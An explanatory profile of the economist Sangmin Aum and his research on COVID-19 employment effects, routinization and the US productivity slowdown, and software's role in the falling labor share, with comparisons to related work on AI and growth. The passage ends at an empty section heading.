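# Sangmin Aum: research on technology, jobs and growth

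## Who is Sangmin Aum, and what has he worked on?

Sangmin Aum is a Korean macroeconomist and an assistant professor at Kyung Hee University in Seoul. Most of his papers study how improvements in technology affect workers and economic growth. He has studied computers, software and, in a 2025 paper on employment in Korea, artificial intelligence (AI). In his doctoral thesis, *Essays on Macroeconomics* (2018), he notes that technological changes are "often biased toward certain tasks or sectoral activities" and asks how this bias affects total output and the jobs people end up in.

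### Career

His first papers were about money. In 2008 he and a co-author examined whether Korea's demand for money, the amount of cash and deposits people want to hold at a given income and interest rate, had stayed stable after the currency crisis of the late 1990s. Three papers in Bank of Korea journals followed. The 2011 paper, which RePEc's *Sangmin Aum* page lists with Hyun Euy Kim as co-author, examines whether money and banking measurably affect monetary policy in Korea. A 2012 paper separates two ways in which a change in the exchange rate affects consumption and investment. The change alters the price of foreign goods relative to domestic ones, and it makes the country as a whole richer or poorer. In 2013 he tested whether uncovered interest parity holds for Korea. Under this condition, the gap between two countries' interest rates equals the expected change in their exchange rate.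 One of his unpublished papers also concerns exchange-rate policy.

Aum turned to technology at Washington University in St. Louis, where he received his doctorate in May 2018. Yongseok Shin chaired his thesis committee, and Aum thanks him for guidance that began when he was still considering the program. Aum was the sole author of one of the thesis's three chapters, on software and the demand for skilled workers, which remains a working paper. Another, written with Shin and Sang Yoon (Tim) Lee, tries to explain the slowdown of US productivity growth and appeared in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2018. The remaining chapter, written with Dongya Koh and Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis, is about how national accounts treat intellectual property.

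In 2019 the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a government-funded policy research institute, published his study of knowledge capital and the division of income between capital and labor. By December 2020 he was at Myongji University, the affiliation he gave in Aum, Lee and Shin (2020), *Inequality of Fear and Self-Quarantine*. By June 2024 RePEc, an online index of economics research, listed him at Kyung Hee University. His recent work also covers topics other than software and AI. In 2024 he published an article on "missing growth" in Korea, meaning growth missing from official statistics, and a co-authored one on the productivity gap between firms in the Seoul area and those elsewhere in the country. A 2025 article with Bongseop Kim and Jungmin Lee is about why people like or dislike their jobs.

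### Co-authors

Shin, Aum's most frequent collaborator, is a professor at Washington University and a research fellow at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. According to CEPR's *Yongseok Shin*, his earlier research was on financial markets in economic development, and his current projects are on technological progress and inequality. Lee is a Reader at Queen Mary University of London. According to the university's *Sang Yoon (Tim) Lee*, he took his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and taught at Mannheim and Toulouse before moving to London in 2018. He studies how inequality changes over time and how it relates to education and occupations.

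RePEc lists eight papers that Aum wrote with Shin, not counting a 2017 conference paper. Lee co-wrote five of them: a 2017 article on employment in the Great Recession, the 2018 productivity paper and three papers on COVID-19. Aum and Shin wrote the other three alone: a 2020 article on why labor's share of income is declining, a 2024 working paper on software and the 2025 paper on AI and other digital technologies. Aum worked on intellectual property in the national accounts with different co-authors, Koh and Santaeulàlia-Llopis, and the three also wrote a 2019 comparison of labor shares across countries.

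### The COVID-19 papers

The pandemic papers have little to do with technology, but they are among his most cited. In June 2024 RePEc counted 81 citations of the study of local outbreaks and jobs and 70 of *Inequality of Fear*, compared with 35 of the 2018 productivity paper. By November 2026 the productivity paper had caught up. EconPapers' *Details about Sangmin Aum*, which counts journal articles separately from their working-paper versions, then showed 44 citations for the productivity article, 41 for *Inequality of Fear* and 26 for the study of local outbreaks.

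That study, *COVID-19 Doesn't Need Lockdowns to Destroy Jobs* (Aum, Lee and Shin, 2021, in *Labour Economics*), estimates the effect of a local outbreak on employment in Korea, which never imposed a lockdown. Until the summer of 2020, only the city of Daegu and the surrounding Gyeongbuk province had a significant number of infections. The outbreak there began after "Patient 31" attended a gathering of the Shincheonji religious sect in Daegu on February 18. Ten days later Korea had 2,337 confirmed cases, 85 percent of them in that region. Because the sect has followers nationwide, Aum, Lee and Shin treat the location of the outbreak as unrelated to the local economy. They use a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in employment in Daegu-Gyeongbuk with the change elsewhere over the same weeks. Anything that hit the whole country equally cancels out, and the remaining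 gap is the effect of the local outbreak.

Between the end of January and the end of February, employment fell by 1.02 percentage points more in Daegu-Gyeongbuk than in the rest of Korea, where it fell by 0.89 percent, according to a monthly government survey of 40,000 employers. Daegu-Gyeongbuk then had 0.39 confirmed infections per thousand people, and the rest of the country had less than 0.01. Dividing 1.02 by the 0.38 difference in infection rates gives the main estimate, that one more infection per thousand people reduces local employment by about 2.7 percent.

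This is an extrapolation, because no region had yet reached one infection per thousand when the February survey closed. Later data gave smaller effects, about 1.8 percent in a household survey in mid-March and 0.8 percent among employers at the end of March. Aum and colleagues suggest that nationwide measures in March, such as the delayed school year and a distancing campaign, narrowed the difference between regions. That is plausible, but it means the 2.7 percent figure is based on a single month of data.

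Employers reduced their workforces mainly by hiring less, with no significant rise in layoffs or resignations. Establishments with fewer than 30 employees accounted for more or less all of the job losses, while those with 300 or more grew. The outbreak reduced the number of temporary workers by 7.2 percent and the number of regular workers by only 0.6 percent. Most people who left work stopped looking for a job, so unemployment hardly changed.

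In the United States and the United Kingdom, which did lock down, employment fell by 5 to 6 percent for each infection per thousand people, about twice the Korean estimate. Aum and colleagues conclude that people's own caution, rather than government orders, may explain much of the job loss there. They acknowledge that this is a rough calculation. The American and British figures are simple ratios of job losses to infections, and they assume, without testing it, that fear of the virus had the same effect on employment in all three countries.

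*Inequality of Fear and Self-Quarantine*, in the *Journal of Public Economics*, models the same problem. On each simulated day, people weigh their income against their fear of infection, decide whether to commute or work from home, and then decide whether to change jobs. Employees, however, have their place of work chosen by managers who ignore their fear, so a frightened employee can respond only by changing occupation. Jobs differ in pay, infection risk and how much less a person produces at home. The model also tracks people as they move from susceptible to infected to recovered, and fear rises with infections. The government can test people, enforce quarantine on those who have symptoms or test positive, or lock everyone down.

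Aum and colleagues fitted the model to Korea and the United Kingdom in 2020 and then swapped the two countries' policies. Under Korean policies, the simulated United Kingdom has fewer than 600 deaths through October 2020 instead of more than 65,000, and loses 0.5 percent of GDP instead of 11 percent. Strict quarantine matters most. When they gave Korea its own level of testing but British enforcement, the combination was less effective against the virus than a lockdown. If the British government does nothing in the simulation, GDP still falls by about 5 percent on average because people stay home out of fear, and deaths pass a million by July.

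In the paper's model, whether there is a trade-off between GDP and public health depends on the time horizon. Extending the British lockdown by 90 days saves 18,000 lives through October but raises the GDP loss from 11 to 13 percent. In the months after that, the shorter lockdown causes the larger GDP loss, as infections climb and people withdraw from work again. Low-skill workers and the self-employed lose the most under every policy because their jobs involve more contact and they produce less when working from home.

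The comparison of 600 deaths with 65,000 assumes that people in Britain would have obeyed quarantine as Koreans did. The model has one parameter for how well quarantine works, which combines policing with willingness to comply. Aum and colleagues set it at 0.94 for Korea after the Daegu outbreak and at 0.55 for the United Kingdom during its lockdown. They also note that fewer than 20 percent of people complied with British instructions to self-isolate, and that Korea already had contact-tracing laws from the 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. The result therefore estimates the benefit of a working quarantine system, and is less informative about what Britain could have set up in February 2020.

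### Terms in his work on technology

Four terms recur in the papers on computers, software and AI.

The **labor share** is the part of national or company income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. The thesis chapter with Koh and Santaeulàlia-Llopis shows how much the measured share depends on accounting rules. National accounts used to treat spending on intellectual property, such as software and research, as an expense used up in production. Newer rules treat it as investment, which adds it to national income, and assign all of the added income to capital. Suppose wages are 60 out of an income of 100, and the new rules add 10. If all 10 go to capital, the labor share drops from 60 percent to 60 out of 110, or about 55 percent, although nobody's pay has changed. If workers are credited with 6 of the 10, it stays at 60 percent.

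Aum and his co-authors find that the official convention produces a falling labor share for 31 OECD countries. When they split the added income between labor and capital, for example according to the costs of research and development, the share has no long-run trend. They call the official assumption arbitrary and extreme. Their own split is also an assumption, though some data support it.

The **elasticity of substitution** is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Economists call the inputs substitutes if it is above one and complements if it is below one. For example, a company might spend equal amounts on bookkeepers and accounting software when the software becomes 10 percent cheaper and wages stay the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, the company uses about 17 percent more software per bookkeeper. This outweighs the lower price,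 so spending on software rises by about 5 percent relative to wages, and the bookkeepers' share of total spending falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, the company uses only about 5 percent more software per bookkeeper, so spending on software falls by about 5 percent relative to wages, and the bookkeepers' share rises. In general, if the relative price of software is multiplied by *p* and the elasticity is *σ*, relative spending on software is multiplied by *p* to the power 1 − *σ*, so the shares stay the same when *σ* is exactly one.

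**Aggregate productivity** is the whole economy's output relative to the inputs used. Its two versions are labor productivity, which is output per worker or per hour, and total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined. If a factory buys a second machine for each worker, its labor productivity will usually rise, but its total factor productivity will rise only if output grows by more than the extra machines would account for.

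**Routine jobs** consist largely of tasks that follow explicit rules, as much clerical and assembly work does. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) quotes the usual definition, from the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, that a task is routine if it can be done "by machines following explicit programmed rules". Many low-paid service jobs are not routine because they are hard to reduce to rules, and their share of employment has grown, as has that of highly skilled work. Routine jobs are mostly in the middle of the skill range, and their share has shrunk. Economists call this pattern job polarization.

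## Why did productivity growth slow while computers spread?

Total factor productivity in the United States grew by 1.46 percent a year in the 1990s, 1.03 percent in the 2000s and 0.38 percent after 2010. The slowdown drew wide attention during the weak recovery from the Great Recession, but Aum, Lee and Shin (2018) argue in *Computerizing Industries and Routinizing Jobs* that it began decades before 2000. In their account, the jobs in which productivity grew fastest kept shrinking as a share of the economy, so their gains added less and less to overall productivity growth. A boom in the computer industry hid this effect until about 2000.

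Aum and colleagues call the drag routinization, meaning that productivity grows faster in routine jobs and the share of people working in them falls. The boom worked through computerization, the growing use of hardware and software as an input in all industries. Many studies use the falling price of information technology as a stand-in for routinization. But using O*NET, a US database that lists the tools used in each occupation, Aum and colleagues found that high-wage occupations use computers the most, while routine work is mainly in middle-wage occupations. Their model therefore treats routinization and computerization separately.

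### The model

The model has ten industries and ten groups of occupations, and leaves out agriculture and government. It builds up output in four steps. First, each industry *i* combines its workers into a single labor input:

Xᵢ = [ Σⱼ νᵢⱼ^(1/σ) · (Mⱼ Lᵢⱼ)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers in occupation *j*, and νᵢⱼ is how heavily the industry relies on them. Mⱼ is the productivity of the occupation, which is the same in every industry, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between occupations. The industry then combines this labor with computer capital Sᵢ, meaning hardware and software:

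Zᵢ = [ ωᵢ^(1/ρᵢ) · Sᵢ^((ρᵢ−1)/ρᵢ) + (1−ωᵢ)^(1/ρᵢ) · Xᵢ^((ρᵢ−1)/ρᵢ) ]^(ρᵢ/(ρᵢ−1))

The elasticity ρᵢ between computers and labor can differ by industry. In the third step the industry adds all its other capital, Kᵢ, and its own productivity, Aᵢ:

Yᵢ = Aᵢ · Kᵢ^αᵢ · Zᵢ^(1−αᵢ)

Finally, the outputs of the ten industries combine into total output, with elasticity ε:

Y = [ Σᵢ γᵢ^(1/ε) · Yᵢ^((ε−1)/ε) ]^(ε/(ε−1))

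One of the ten industries makes the computers that all ten use. Aum and colleagues treat computers as capital, not as intermediate inputs (materials that a company uses up), because computers made up 14 percent of all investment between 1980 and 2010 but only 2 percent of intermediate inputs.

The occupation data come from the US census and the industry data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Aum and colleagues fitted the model exactly to 1980, then let productivity in each occupation and industry grow at its own constant rate until 2010, except in the computer industry, where it follows the actual ups and downs. The test is fairly demanding because productivity growth never slows in any other occupation or industry in the model.

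They estimated an elasticity between industries of 0.765 from industry data and set the elasticity between occupations at 0.815, the value that best matches changes in employment. Both are below one, so industries complement each other, and so do occupations. The elasticity between computers and labor is above one in all ten industries, ranging from 1.21 in finance, insurance and real estate to 1.84 in the computer industry, so computers substitute for labor.

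### How fast progress in some jobs slows the total

For example, if an economy has two jobs with equal weight, and productivity grows by 3 percent a year in one and 1 percent in the other, total productivity grows by 2 percent. If the weight of the faster-growing job falls to one third, total growth falls to about 1.67 percent, although productivity growth has not slowed in either job.

The weight falls because the jobs are complements. If a factory's machine operators become twice as productive, it has little use for twice as much machine work unless it also gets more from its drivers, clerks and managers, so it moves people out of machine work. In the model, the ratio of employment in two occupations within an industry changes in proportion to the ratio of their productivities raised to the power σ − 1, which is −0.185. By 2010 the productivity of machine operators has risen almost twelvefold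 relative to that of low-skill service workers. The formula then implies that the number of machine operators per low-skill service worker falls by about 37 percent.

The same logic applies between industries, where economists have known it since the 1960s as Baumol's disease. Manufacturing becomes more productive and shrinks, while services, where productivity grows slowly, make up more of the economy. By this logic the computer industry should have shrunk more than any other. The total factor productivity of hardware makers grew by 16 percent a year on average, yet employment in the computer industry barely fell, and its share of production stayed between 3 and 4 percent. Aum and colleagues attribute this to the industry's role as a supplier. When its productivity rises, computers get cheaper and every other industry buys more of them, which keeps the computer industry from shrinking.

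In the calibrated model, the computer industry's productivity nearly doubles in the 1980s, rises 3.7-fold in the 1990s and nearly doubles again in the 2000s. In the illustration, suppose a computer industry makes up 3 percent of the economy and its productivity grows by 11 percent a year. Total growth then returns to about 1.95 percent, which almost hides the effect of the shift between the two jobs. If the computer industry's growth halves, total growth falls to about 1.78 percent. Most of the underlying loss in growth happened earlier, even though the slowdown appears to be new.

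### The counterfactuals

Aum and colleagues estimated each force's effect by rerunning the model without it. They measured aggregate productivity as a form of total factor productivity that counts computers separately from other capital.

If the computer industry has no productivity growth in the model, aggregate productivity rises by 13 percent between 1980 and 2010 instead of 20 percent, and it grows more slowly each decade. In the 1990s, it grows by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.8 percent. That is a large effect for an industry of this size. The effect on output is even larger because all industries also end up with fewer computers. Output grows by 63 percent over the thirty years, about half as much as in the full model.

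In a second simulation, productivity grows at the same rate in all occupations, so there is no routinization. Aggregate productivity growth stays near 0.8 percent a year for all three decades. When all industries instead share a common growth rate and occupations still differ, growth falls almost as much as in the full model. Aum and coauthors conclude that most of the slowdown comes from shifts between occupations rather than the shifts between industries that Baumol's disease describes. They note that the comparison is imperfect because giving all industries the same growth rate also removes the computer boom.

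The three had already separated changes specific to occupations from changes specific to industries in their 2017 article on the Great Recession.

### How well does the explanation hold up?

The model was not fitted to aggregate productivity, so the following comparison is a real test.

| Average annual growth, percent | Productivity, data | Productivity, model | Output, data | Output, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
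| 1980s | 0.43 | 0.85 | 3.41 | 3.81 |
| 1990s | 1.26 | 0.73 | 3.75 | 3.28 |
| 2000s | 0.44 | 0.34 | 1.54 | 1.30 |

The model tracks output well. It also produces a productivity slowdown in the 2000s, but only about half as large as the actual one. Productivity growth falls by 0.39 percentage points from the 1990s in the model and by 0.82 in the data. The model does not reproduce the strong productivity growth of the 1990s. Aum and colleagues attribute the low figure for the 1980s to the recession early in that decade, and productivity grew by 1.18 percent a year from 1982 to 1990. The model may therefore explain a good part of the slowdown, but other causes may have contributed too.

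A bigger weakness is that nobody can directly observe an occupation's productivity. Aum and colleagues infer it from employment, so they treat a shrinking occupation as one whose productivity grew quickly. Some results are hard to take literally. In the model, managers become about 90 percent less productive relative to low-skill service workers between 1980 and 2010, only because their share of employment grew. The productivity estimates also include the effects of anything else that raised demand for managers or reduced demand for machine operators, such as moving factory work abroad.

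The argument also holds only if the elasticity of substitution between occupations is below one. At one, the weights of the jobs would not change. Above one, the fast-improving jobs would expand and aggregate growth would speed up. Employment data alone are not enough to tell whether jobs are complements or substitutes, because a job can shrink either when it improves quickly and jobs are complements or when it improves slowly and they are substitutes. The best evidence for complements comes from outside the model. In industries that had more routine jobs in 1980, total factor productivity grew faster over the next thirty years, and industries where it grew faster tended to lose employment.

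Aum and colleagues also tried elasticities between occupations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, and their estimates of the elasticities between computers and labor hardly changed. The largest change was in construction, where the estimate was 1.58 at the lowest value and 1.70 at their preferred one. When the elasticity between occupations was above 0.815, the fit quickly got worse, and near one the model had no solution. The stability of the computer-labor estimates is reassuring, but they report no similar check on the productivity counterfactuals, which are the main result.

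### The labor share

In the model, computers substitute for labor, so cheaper computers also reduce the labor share. The US labor share fell by about 5 percentage points between 1980 and 2010, and Aum and colleagues attribute 4 of those points to computerization, mostly in the 1990s. The model follows the national trend closely even though they did not fit it to the labor share, but it matches individual industries less well. It also assumes a fixed income share for all other capital in each industry, so machines and buildings could not explain any of the decline.

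### Could the slowdown be a measurement error?

Another possible explanation is that productivity growth slowed less than the statistics suggest. Official figures may miss growth when new products replace old ones. Suppose a restaurant closes and a better one opens in its place at the same prices. Customers get more for their money, but the statistical office cannot compare the two directly, so it typically assumes that the price changed as it did at restaurants that stayed open. If new restaurants improve on the ones they replace by more than surviving restaurants improve, the office overstates inflation and understates growth.

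Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2019), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, estimated the size of this error from market shares, because surviving businesses should lose customers to newcomers if the newcomers are better. Using census data on US businesses that opened and closed between 1983 and 2013, they found about half a percentage point of missing growth per year, mostly from hotels and restaurants. Because missing growth did not increase much after 2005, they conclude that it does not explain the slowdown. For Japan, Kodama and Li, in *Missing Growth in the Lost Decade*, estimated missing growth at 0.39 percentage points a year between 1997 and 2009, mostly outside manufacturing.

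Aum's own 2024 article on Korea, *Missing Growth and Economic Fluctuations*, studies how missing growth is connected with the business cycle.

The 2018 paper identifies a measurement error in the opposite direction. Computers wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a dollar invested in them has to earn more per year than a dollar invested in a building. Standard calculations treat the two dollars as equivalent, which understates how much the growing stock of computers contributed to output and credits the difference to productivity. Aum and colleagues calculate that the usual method overstated US total factor productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2010. That is nearly as large as the missing growth that Aghion and colleagues found, so the two errors would roughly cancel out.

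### Weak links and the gains from AI

Complementarity is also central to recent work on what AI could do for growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the economy as a large set of tasks that either people or machines can do. They assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, which makes every task a "weak link", meaning that slow tasks limit total output however much the economy produces in others.

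One of their experiments closely resembles the routinization argument. They stop automation in 1950, so machines keep improving at the tasks they already do but never take over new ones. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 is 0.4 percent instead of 42 percent. The fast progress of machines then has little effect on the whole economy, and all growth in total factor productivity since 1950 disappears. In the actual economy, machines kept taking over new tasks, which kept the fast-improving tasks from shrinking as a share of the economy. In Aum and colleagues' model, computers replace labor in general and never take over a particular job, so this process is absent.

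For AI, Jones and Tonetti derive a formula. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, GDP is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*) to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is now the elasticity between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, producing unlimited software at no cost would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by 50 percent.

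Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which AI automates research as well. Growth accelerates slowly for at least 75 years. If automation continues at its pace since 1950, output is 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19 percent higher in 2060. If AI also raises research productivity by a one-time 25 percent, the gain by 2040 is 22 percent. Jones and Tonetti call the results very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 45 percent of productivity growth instead of all of it.

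Jones and Tonetti also present evidence that casts doubt on the 2018 paper's account of the labor share. In that paper's model, the income that labor loses within an industry goes to computers. But according to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income paid to computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. They interpret the decline as evidence that the elasticity is below one. The two papers may not count the same equipment and software, but a rise of 0.6 percentage points is much smaller than the 4 points that Aum and colleagues attribute to computerization.

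The "weak links" forecasts for AI are very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which economists have not estimated precisely. If it is 0.75 instead of 0.5, unlimited cognitive work multiplies GDP by 3.4 instead of 1.5. At 0.815, the value that Aum and colleagues use for occupations, the formula gives a factor of about six. Occupations are much broader than tasks, though, so that value may not apply to tasks.

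## Does software replace workers?

Aum's 2018 productivity paper treated hardware and software as one input, computers, and found that computers substitute for labor. In his later work with Shin, software substitutes for labor, while machines and other equipment complement it. They started from the timing of the fall in the US labor share. In *Why Is the Labor Share Declining?* (2020), Aum and Shin show that the share fell more steeply from 2000, when companies were rapidly increasing their investment in software. This investment affected services more than manufacturing, and high-skill jobs more than routine ones.

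A leading explanation for the decline in the labor share is that capital goods became cheaper and companies used them in place of workers. Cheaper capital reduces the labor share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one. Studies of whole economies tend to find that it is, but most studies of individual companies and factories find that it is below one, which implies that cheaper capital should have raised the labor share. Aum and Shin (2024), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, try to resolve this conflict by splitting capital into equipment and software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution with labor of 0.6 for equipment and 1.6 for software.

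### Evidence from Korean companies

Korean accounting standards require companies to record the software they buy as a separate asset on their balance sheets. In the May 2022 draft of *Is Software Eating the World?*, Aum and Shin followed listed companies and larger unlisted ones from 2000 to 2018. When a company's software assets were higher by one percent of its value added (the income it generates for workers and owners), its labor share fell by about 1.1 percentage points more over the next year, and its sales grew about 1.5 percent faster. Its total factor productivity and its markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost, also tended to rise faster. Equipment had no significant relationship with the labor share.

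Swings in value added could explain part of this pattern. A bad year lowers value added, which raises both the software measure and the labor share. The labor share then falls as value added recovers, and the fall looks like an effect of software. But the same problem would affect equipment, which shows no such pattern.

To estimate the elasticities, Aum and Shin compared manufacturing establishments in different districts in 2015. They assumed that software and machines cost the same throughout Korea, while wages differ. If establishments in high-wage districts spend more on software relative to other inputs, software substitutes for labor. If they spend less on equipment relative to wages, equipment complements labor. Aum and Shin adjusted local wages for education, experience and demographics so that they would not mistake a highly educated workforce for expensive labor.

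Productive, software-heavy companies may themselves push up local wages, so Aum and Shin used a shift-share design, which combines each district's initial mix of service industries with the national growth of those industries. Growing service industries draw workers away from factories and raise wages for reasons that should be unrelated to the factories' technology. Two industries, research and development and business support, account for nearly all of the variation the method relies on. Aum and Shin find this reassuring because workers in those industries can easily move into manufacturing. But factories near research centers may use more software for other reasons, such as easier access to programmers, and the method would then overstate substitution.

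The draft's main elasticity estimates are 0.49 for equipment and 1.70 for software. The software estimate is clearly above one, with a standard error of 0.23, but two robustness checks give weaker results that do not rule out an elasticity of one. The software estimate is 1.47 (standard error 0.42) among establishments that report owning any software, and 1.16 (standard error 0.20) when the model combines the inputs in a different order. The equipment estimate has also varied between versions of the paper. ZEW, a German research institute, gives 0.3 for equipment and 1.6 for software in its seminar notice *Is Software Eating the World?*

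### How cheaper software lowers the labor share

Suppose a company uses only labor and one type of capital, and the price of that capital halves relative to wages. The ratio of its capital spending to its wage bill then changes by a factor of 0.5^(1−σ), where σ is the elasticity. This factor is about 1.52 for software, which has an elasticity of 1.6, and about 0.76 for equipment, which has an elasticity of 0.6. If wages were originally 90 percent of the company's costs, labor's share falls to about 86 percent with software and rises to about 92 percent with equipment.

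The companies in Aum and Shin's model use three inputs and combine them in two steps. Leaving out the terms for economy-wide technology, company *i* first combines labor Lᵢ and equipment Kᵢ into a bundle Xᵢ, and then combines the bundle with software Sᵢ to produce its value added Yᵢ:

Xᵢ = [ aᵢ · Lᵢ^((σₑ−1)/σₑ) + bᵢ · Kᵢ^((σₑ−1)/σₑ) ]^(σₑ/(σₑ−1))

Yᵢ = [ Xᵢ^((σₛ−1)/σₛ) + cᵢ · Sᵢ^((σₛ−1)/σₛ) ]^(σₛ/(σₛ−1))

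The weights aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ differ between companies. The elasticity is σₑ for equipment and σₛ for software. In this model, the factor of 1.52 applies to the ratio of software spending to combined spending on wages and equipment. If a company spends 60 percent of its costs on wages, 30 percent on equipment and 10 percent on software, and the price of software halves, labor's share of costs falls to about 57 percent and equipment's share falls to about 28.5 percent.

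Cheaper software also raises markups, because a company whose costs fall keeps part of the savings instead of passing them all on to customers. Suppose a company has costs of 100, including 60 in wages, and a markup of 1.2. Its income is 120, and the labor share is 50 percent. If the markup rises to 1.25, the labor share falls to 48 percent, even though wages are still 60 percent of costs.

The remaining channel is the shift of business between companies. Those that use the most software benefit most when it gets cheaper, so they take business from the others. In the Korean data, these companies have higher markups and lower labor shares, so their growth lowers the national labor share. The model does not guarantee this result. If software-intensive companies had little equipment and above-average labor shares, their growth would raise the national share.

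This reallocation makes the elasticity for the whole economy larger than the elasticity within a company. In the May 2022 draft, the economy-wide elasticity for a change in the price of software is a weighted average of the within-company elasticity, 1.70, and the elasticity of substitution between different companies' products, 3.57, which measures how strongly customers shift toward companies whose prices fall. The weights are 83 and 17 percent, and the result is 2.02. A similar calculation raises the equipment elasticity from 0.49 to 0.90, which is still below one, so reallocation alone cannot explain why studies of whole economies find that capital substitutes for labor.

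### How much of Korea's decline does software explain?

Aum and Shin attribute two-thirds of the decline in Korea's labor share between 1990 and 2018 to software. The following breakdown comes from *Software as a cause for decline of labour's share of income* (2024), a blog post that quotes their paper at length. Software accounts for 2.9 percentage points of the 4.4-point decline. Of this effect, 52 percent comes from higher markups and 48 percent from substitution. The markup effect is split almost equally between companies raising their own markups and production moving to companies whose markups were already high. Nearly all of the substitution happens within companies.

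Cheaper equipment made little difference because its effects offset each other. Equipment complements labor, so a lower price raises labor's share of costs, but lower costs also lead companies to raise their markups.

Software's estimated role has grown with each version of the paper, mainly because Aum and Shin added markups to the model. They kept markups fixed in the main calculation of their May 2022 draft but let them vary in their September 2022 slides.

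| Version | Elasticity, equipment and labor | Elasticity, software and labor | Part of the decline due to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 draft | 0.49 | 1.70 | 51% |
| September 2022 slides | 0.49 | 1.70 | 61% |
| 2024 paper | 0.6 | 1.6 | about 66% |

These percentages are less certain than the finding that software and labor are substitutes. In the 2022 draft, Aum and Shin apply elasticities from manufacturing to the whole economy because Korea's national accounts lack the necessary detail by industry. Korea's official price index also misses much of the improvement in software quality, so they adjusted it with a method that US statisticians use. With a smaller adjustment, software prices would fall less and the estimated effect on the labor share would be smaller. The labor share fell most between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, when income from software was growing fastest,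 but Korea's currency crisis happened in the same period, which makes the effect of software harder to separate.

With the markup channel, Aum and Shin partly answer Jones and Tonetti's evidence that only a small share of US business income goes to computers. If cheaper software raises profits, much of its effect on the labor share does not appear in software's share of income. Measuring only the growth of that share therefore understates software's role by more than half, they say. The substitution channel still requires that share to grow, so their answer does not fully resolve the problem for the 2018 paper, which has no markup channel.

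### Why demand for high-skill work weakened

In the Korean company data, software was associated with a larger fall in the share of income paid to non-production staff than in the share paid to production workers. Aum had already studied how software affects high-skill work in *The Rise of Software and Skill Demand Reversal*, the thesis chapter he wrote alone. The *International Economic Review* rejected it but invited him to submit a new version.

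High-skill occupations in the United States expanded quickly in the 1980s and 1990s. Their growth then slowed, while low-skill service jobs grew faster. In *The great reversal in the demand for skill and cognitive tasks*, Beaudry and co-authors document a decline in demand for cognitive work since about 2000, even as the number of highly educated workers kept rising.

To find out which jobs use which technology, Aum combined national investment figures with the lists of tools in O*NET, the US occupation database. For example, he divided total investment in metalworking machinery among occupations according to how many such tools each uses. He found that middle-skill jobs use equipment most intensively and high-skill jobs use software most intensively. The measure is rough because it treats every tool in a category as equally expensive.

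In his model, workers choose occupations according to their skills, and innovators choose whether to develop new equipment or new software. When equipment becomes cheaper to produce, productivity rises most in middle-skill jobs. Because jobs at different skill levels are complements, the economy then needs fewer people in middle-skill jobs, and workers move to high-skill and low-skill ones. With fewer people in the jobs that use the most equipment, developing equipment becomes less profitable than developing software. More software then makes high-skill jobs more productive, which holds back high-skill employment for the same reason that middle-skill employment fell.

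Aum tested parts of this account by comparing industries. In those where equipment prices fell faster relative to software prices, routine jobs shrank more relative to cognitive ones, and companies increased their spending on in-house software relative to other research and development.

He then fitted the model to US data and simulated 1980 to 2010. By 2010, the actual share of workers in cognitive occupations was 4.2 percentage points below its 1980s trend. The model produced a gap of 3.1 points, or 75 percent of the actual one. When Aum turned off innovation in the model, the gap shrank to 0.6 points. The model also reproduced 70 percent of the faster growth in low-skill service jobs and 63 percent of the rise in software investment relative to industrial equipment.

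The employment results depend heavily on how he measures progress in making equipment and software. The 75 percent figure comes from productivity data for the industries that produce them. When he uses the prices of industrial equipment and software instead, the model explains 49 percent of the gap in cognitive jobs and 40 percent of the extra growth in low-skill jobs. Software may be an important reason for the reversal, but these results are consistent with many others.

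The model's elasticity between software and labor is 1.43, close to the Korean estimate. But Aum chose this value to match the decline in the US labor share, so it is not independent evidence that software substitutes for labor.

In *Unslicing the pie*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini find a similar pattern for AI innovation in European regions since 2000. Each doubling of a region's AI innovation is associated with a 0.7 to 1.6 percent lower labor share, and workers with high and medium skills are hurt most.

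### Is the decline an accounting effect?

Aum has also contributed to a rival explanation, that the labor share has fallen because national accounts credit all income from software and other intellectual property to capital. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng made this argument in a 2020 paper. In Aum's study of OECD countries with Koh and Santaeulàlia-Llopis, crediting workers with part of that income removes the trends in the labor share, the ratio of capital to output and the rate of return on capital. They have since revised this study under the title *Resilient Kaldor*, after the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who listed a stable labor share among the basic facts of economic growth. Aum's 2019 KDI study of knowledge capital, in Korean, is on a related question.

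Aum and Shin present the two explanations as compatible. Software is one of the better-measured types of intellectual property, and its falling price gives companies a reason to invest more in it. But the explanations conflict over how much the labor share has declined. Aum and Shin try to explain the decline shown in the official accounts. If the people who develop software earn part of the income credited to capital, the true decline is smaller and there is less for cheaper software to explain, or nothing if the labor share has no trend at all.

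This objection applies less to the estimated elasticities because they rely mainly on companies' own records of wages and software. Software may therefore replace labor within companies even if part of the national decline is an accounting effect. But company records are incomplete, because they count only software bought from outside as a software asset and may not count software rented online as an asset at all. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) identify cloud services as a source of error in measuring AI in national accounts. Their draft has the same title as Aum and Shin's paper, *Is Software Eating the World?*, but is unrelated to it.

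### Can wages rise while the labor share falls?

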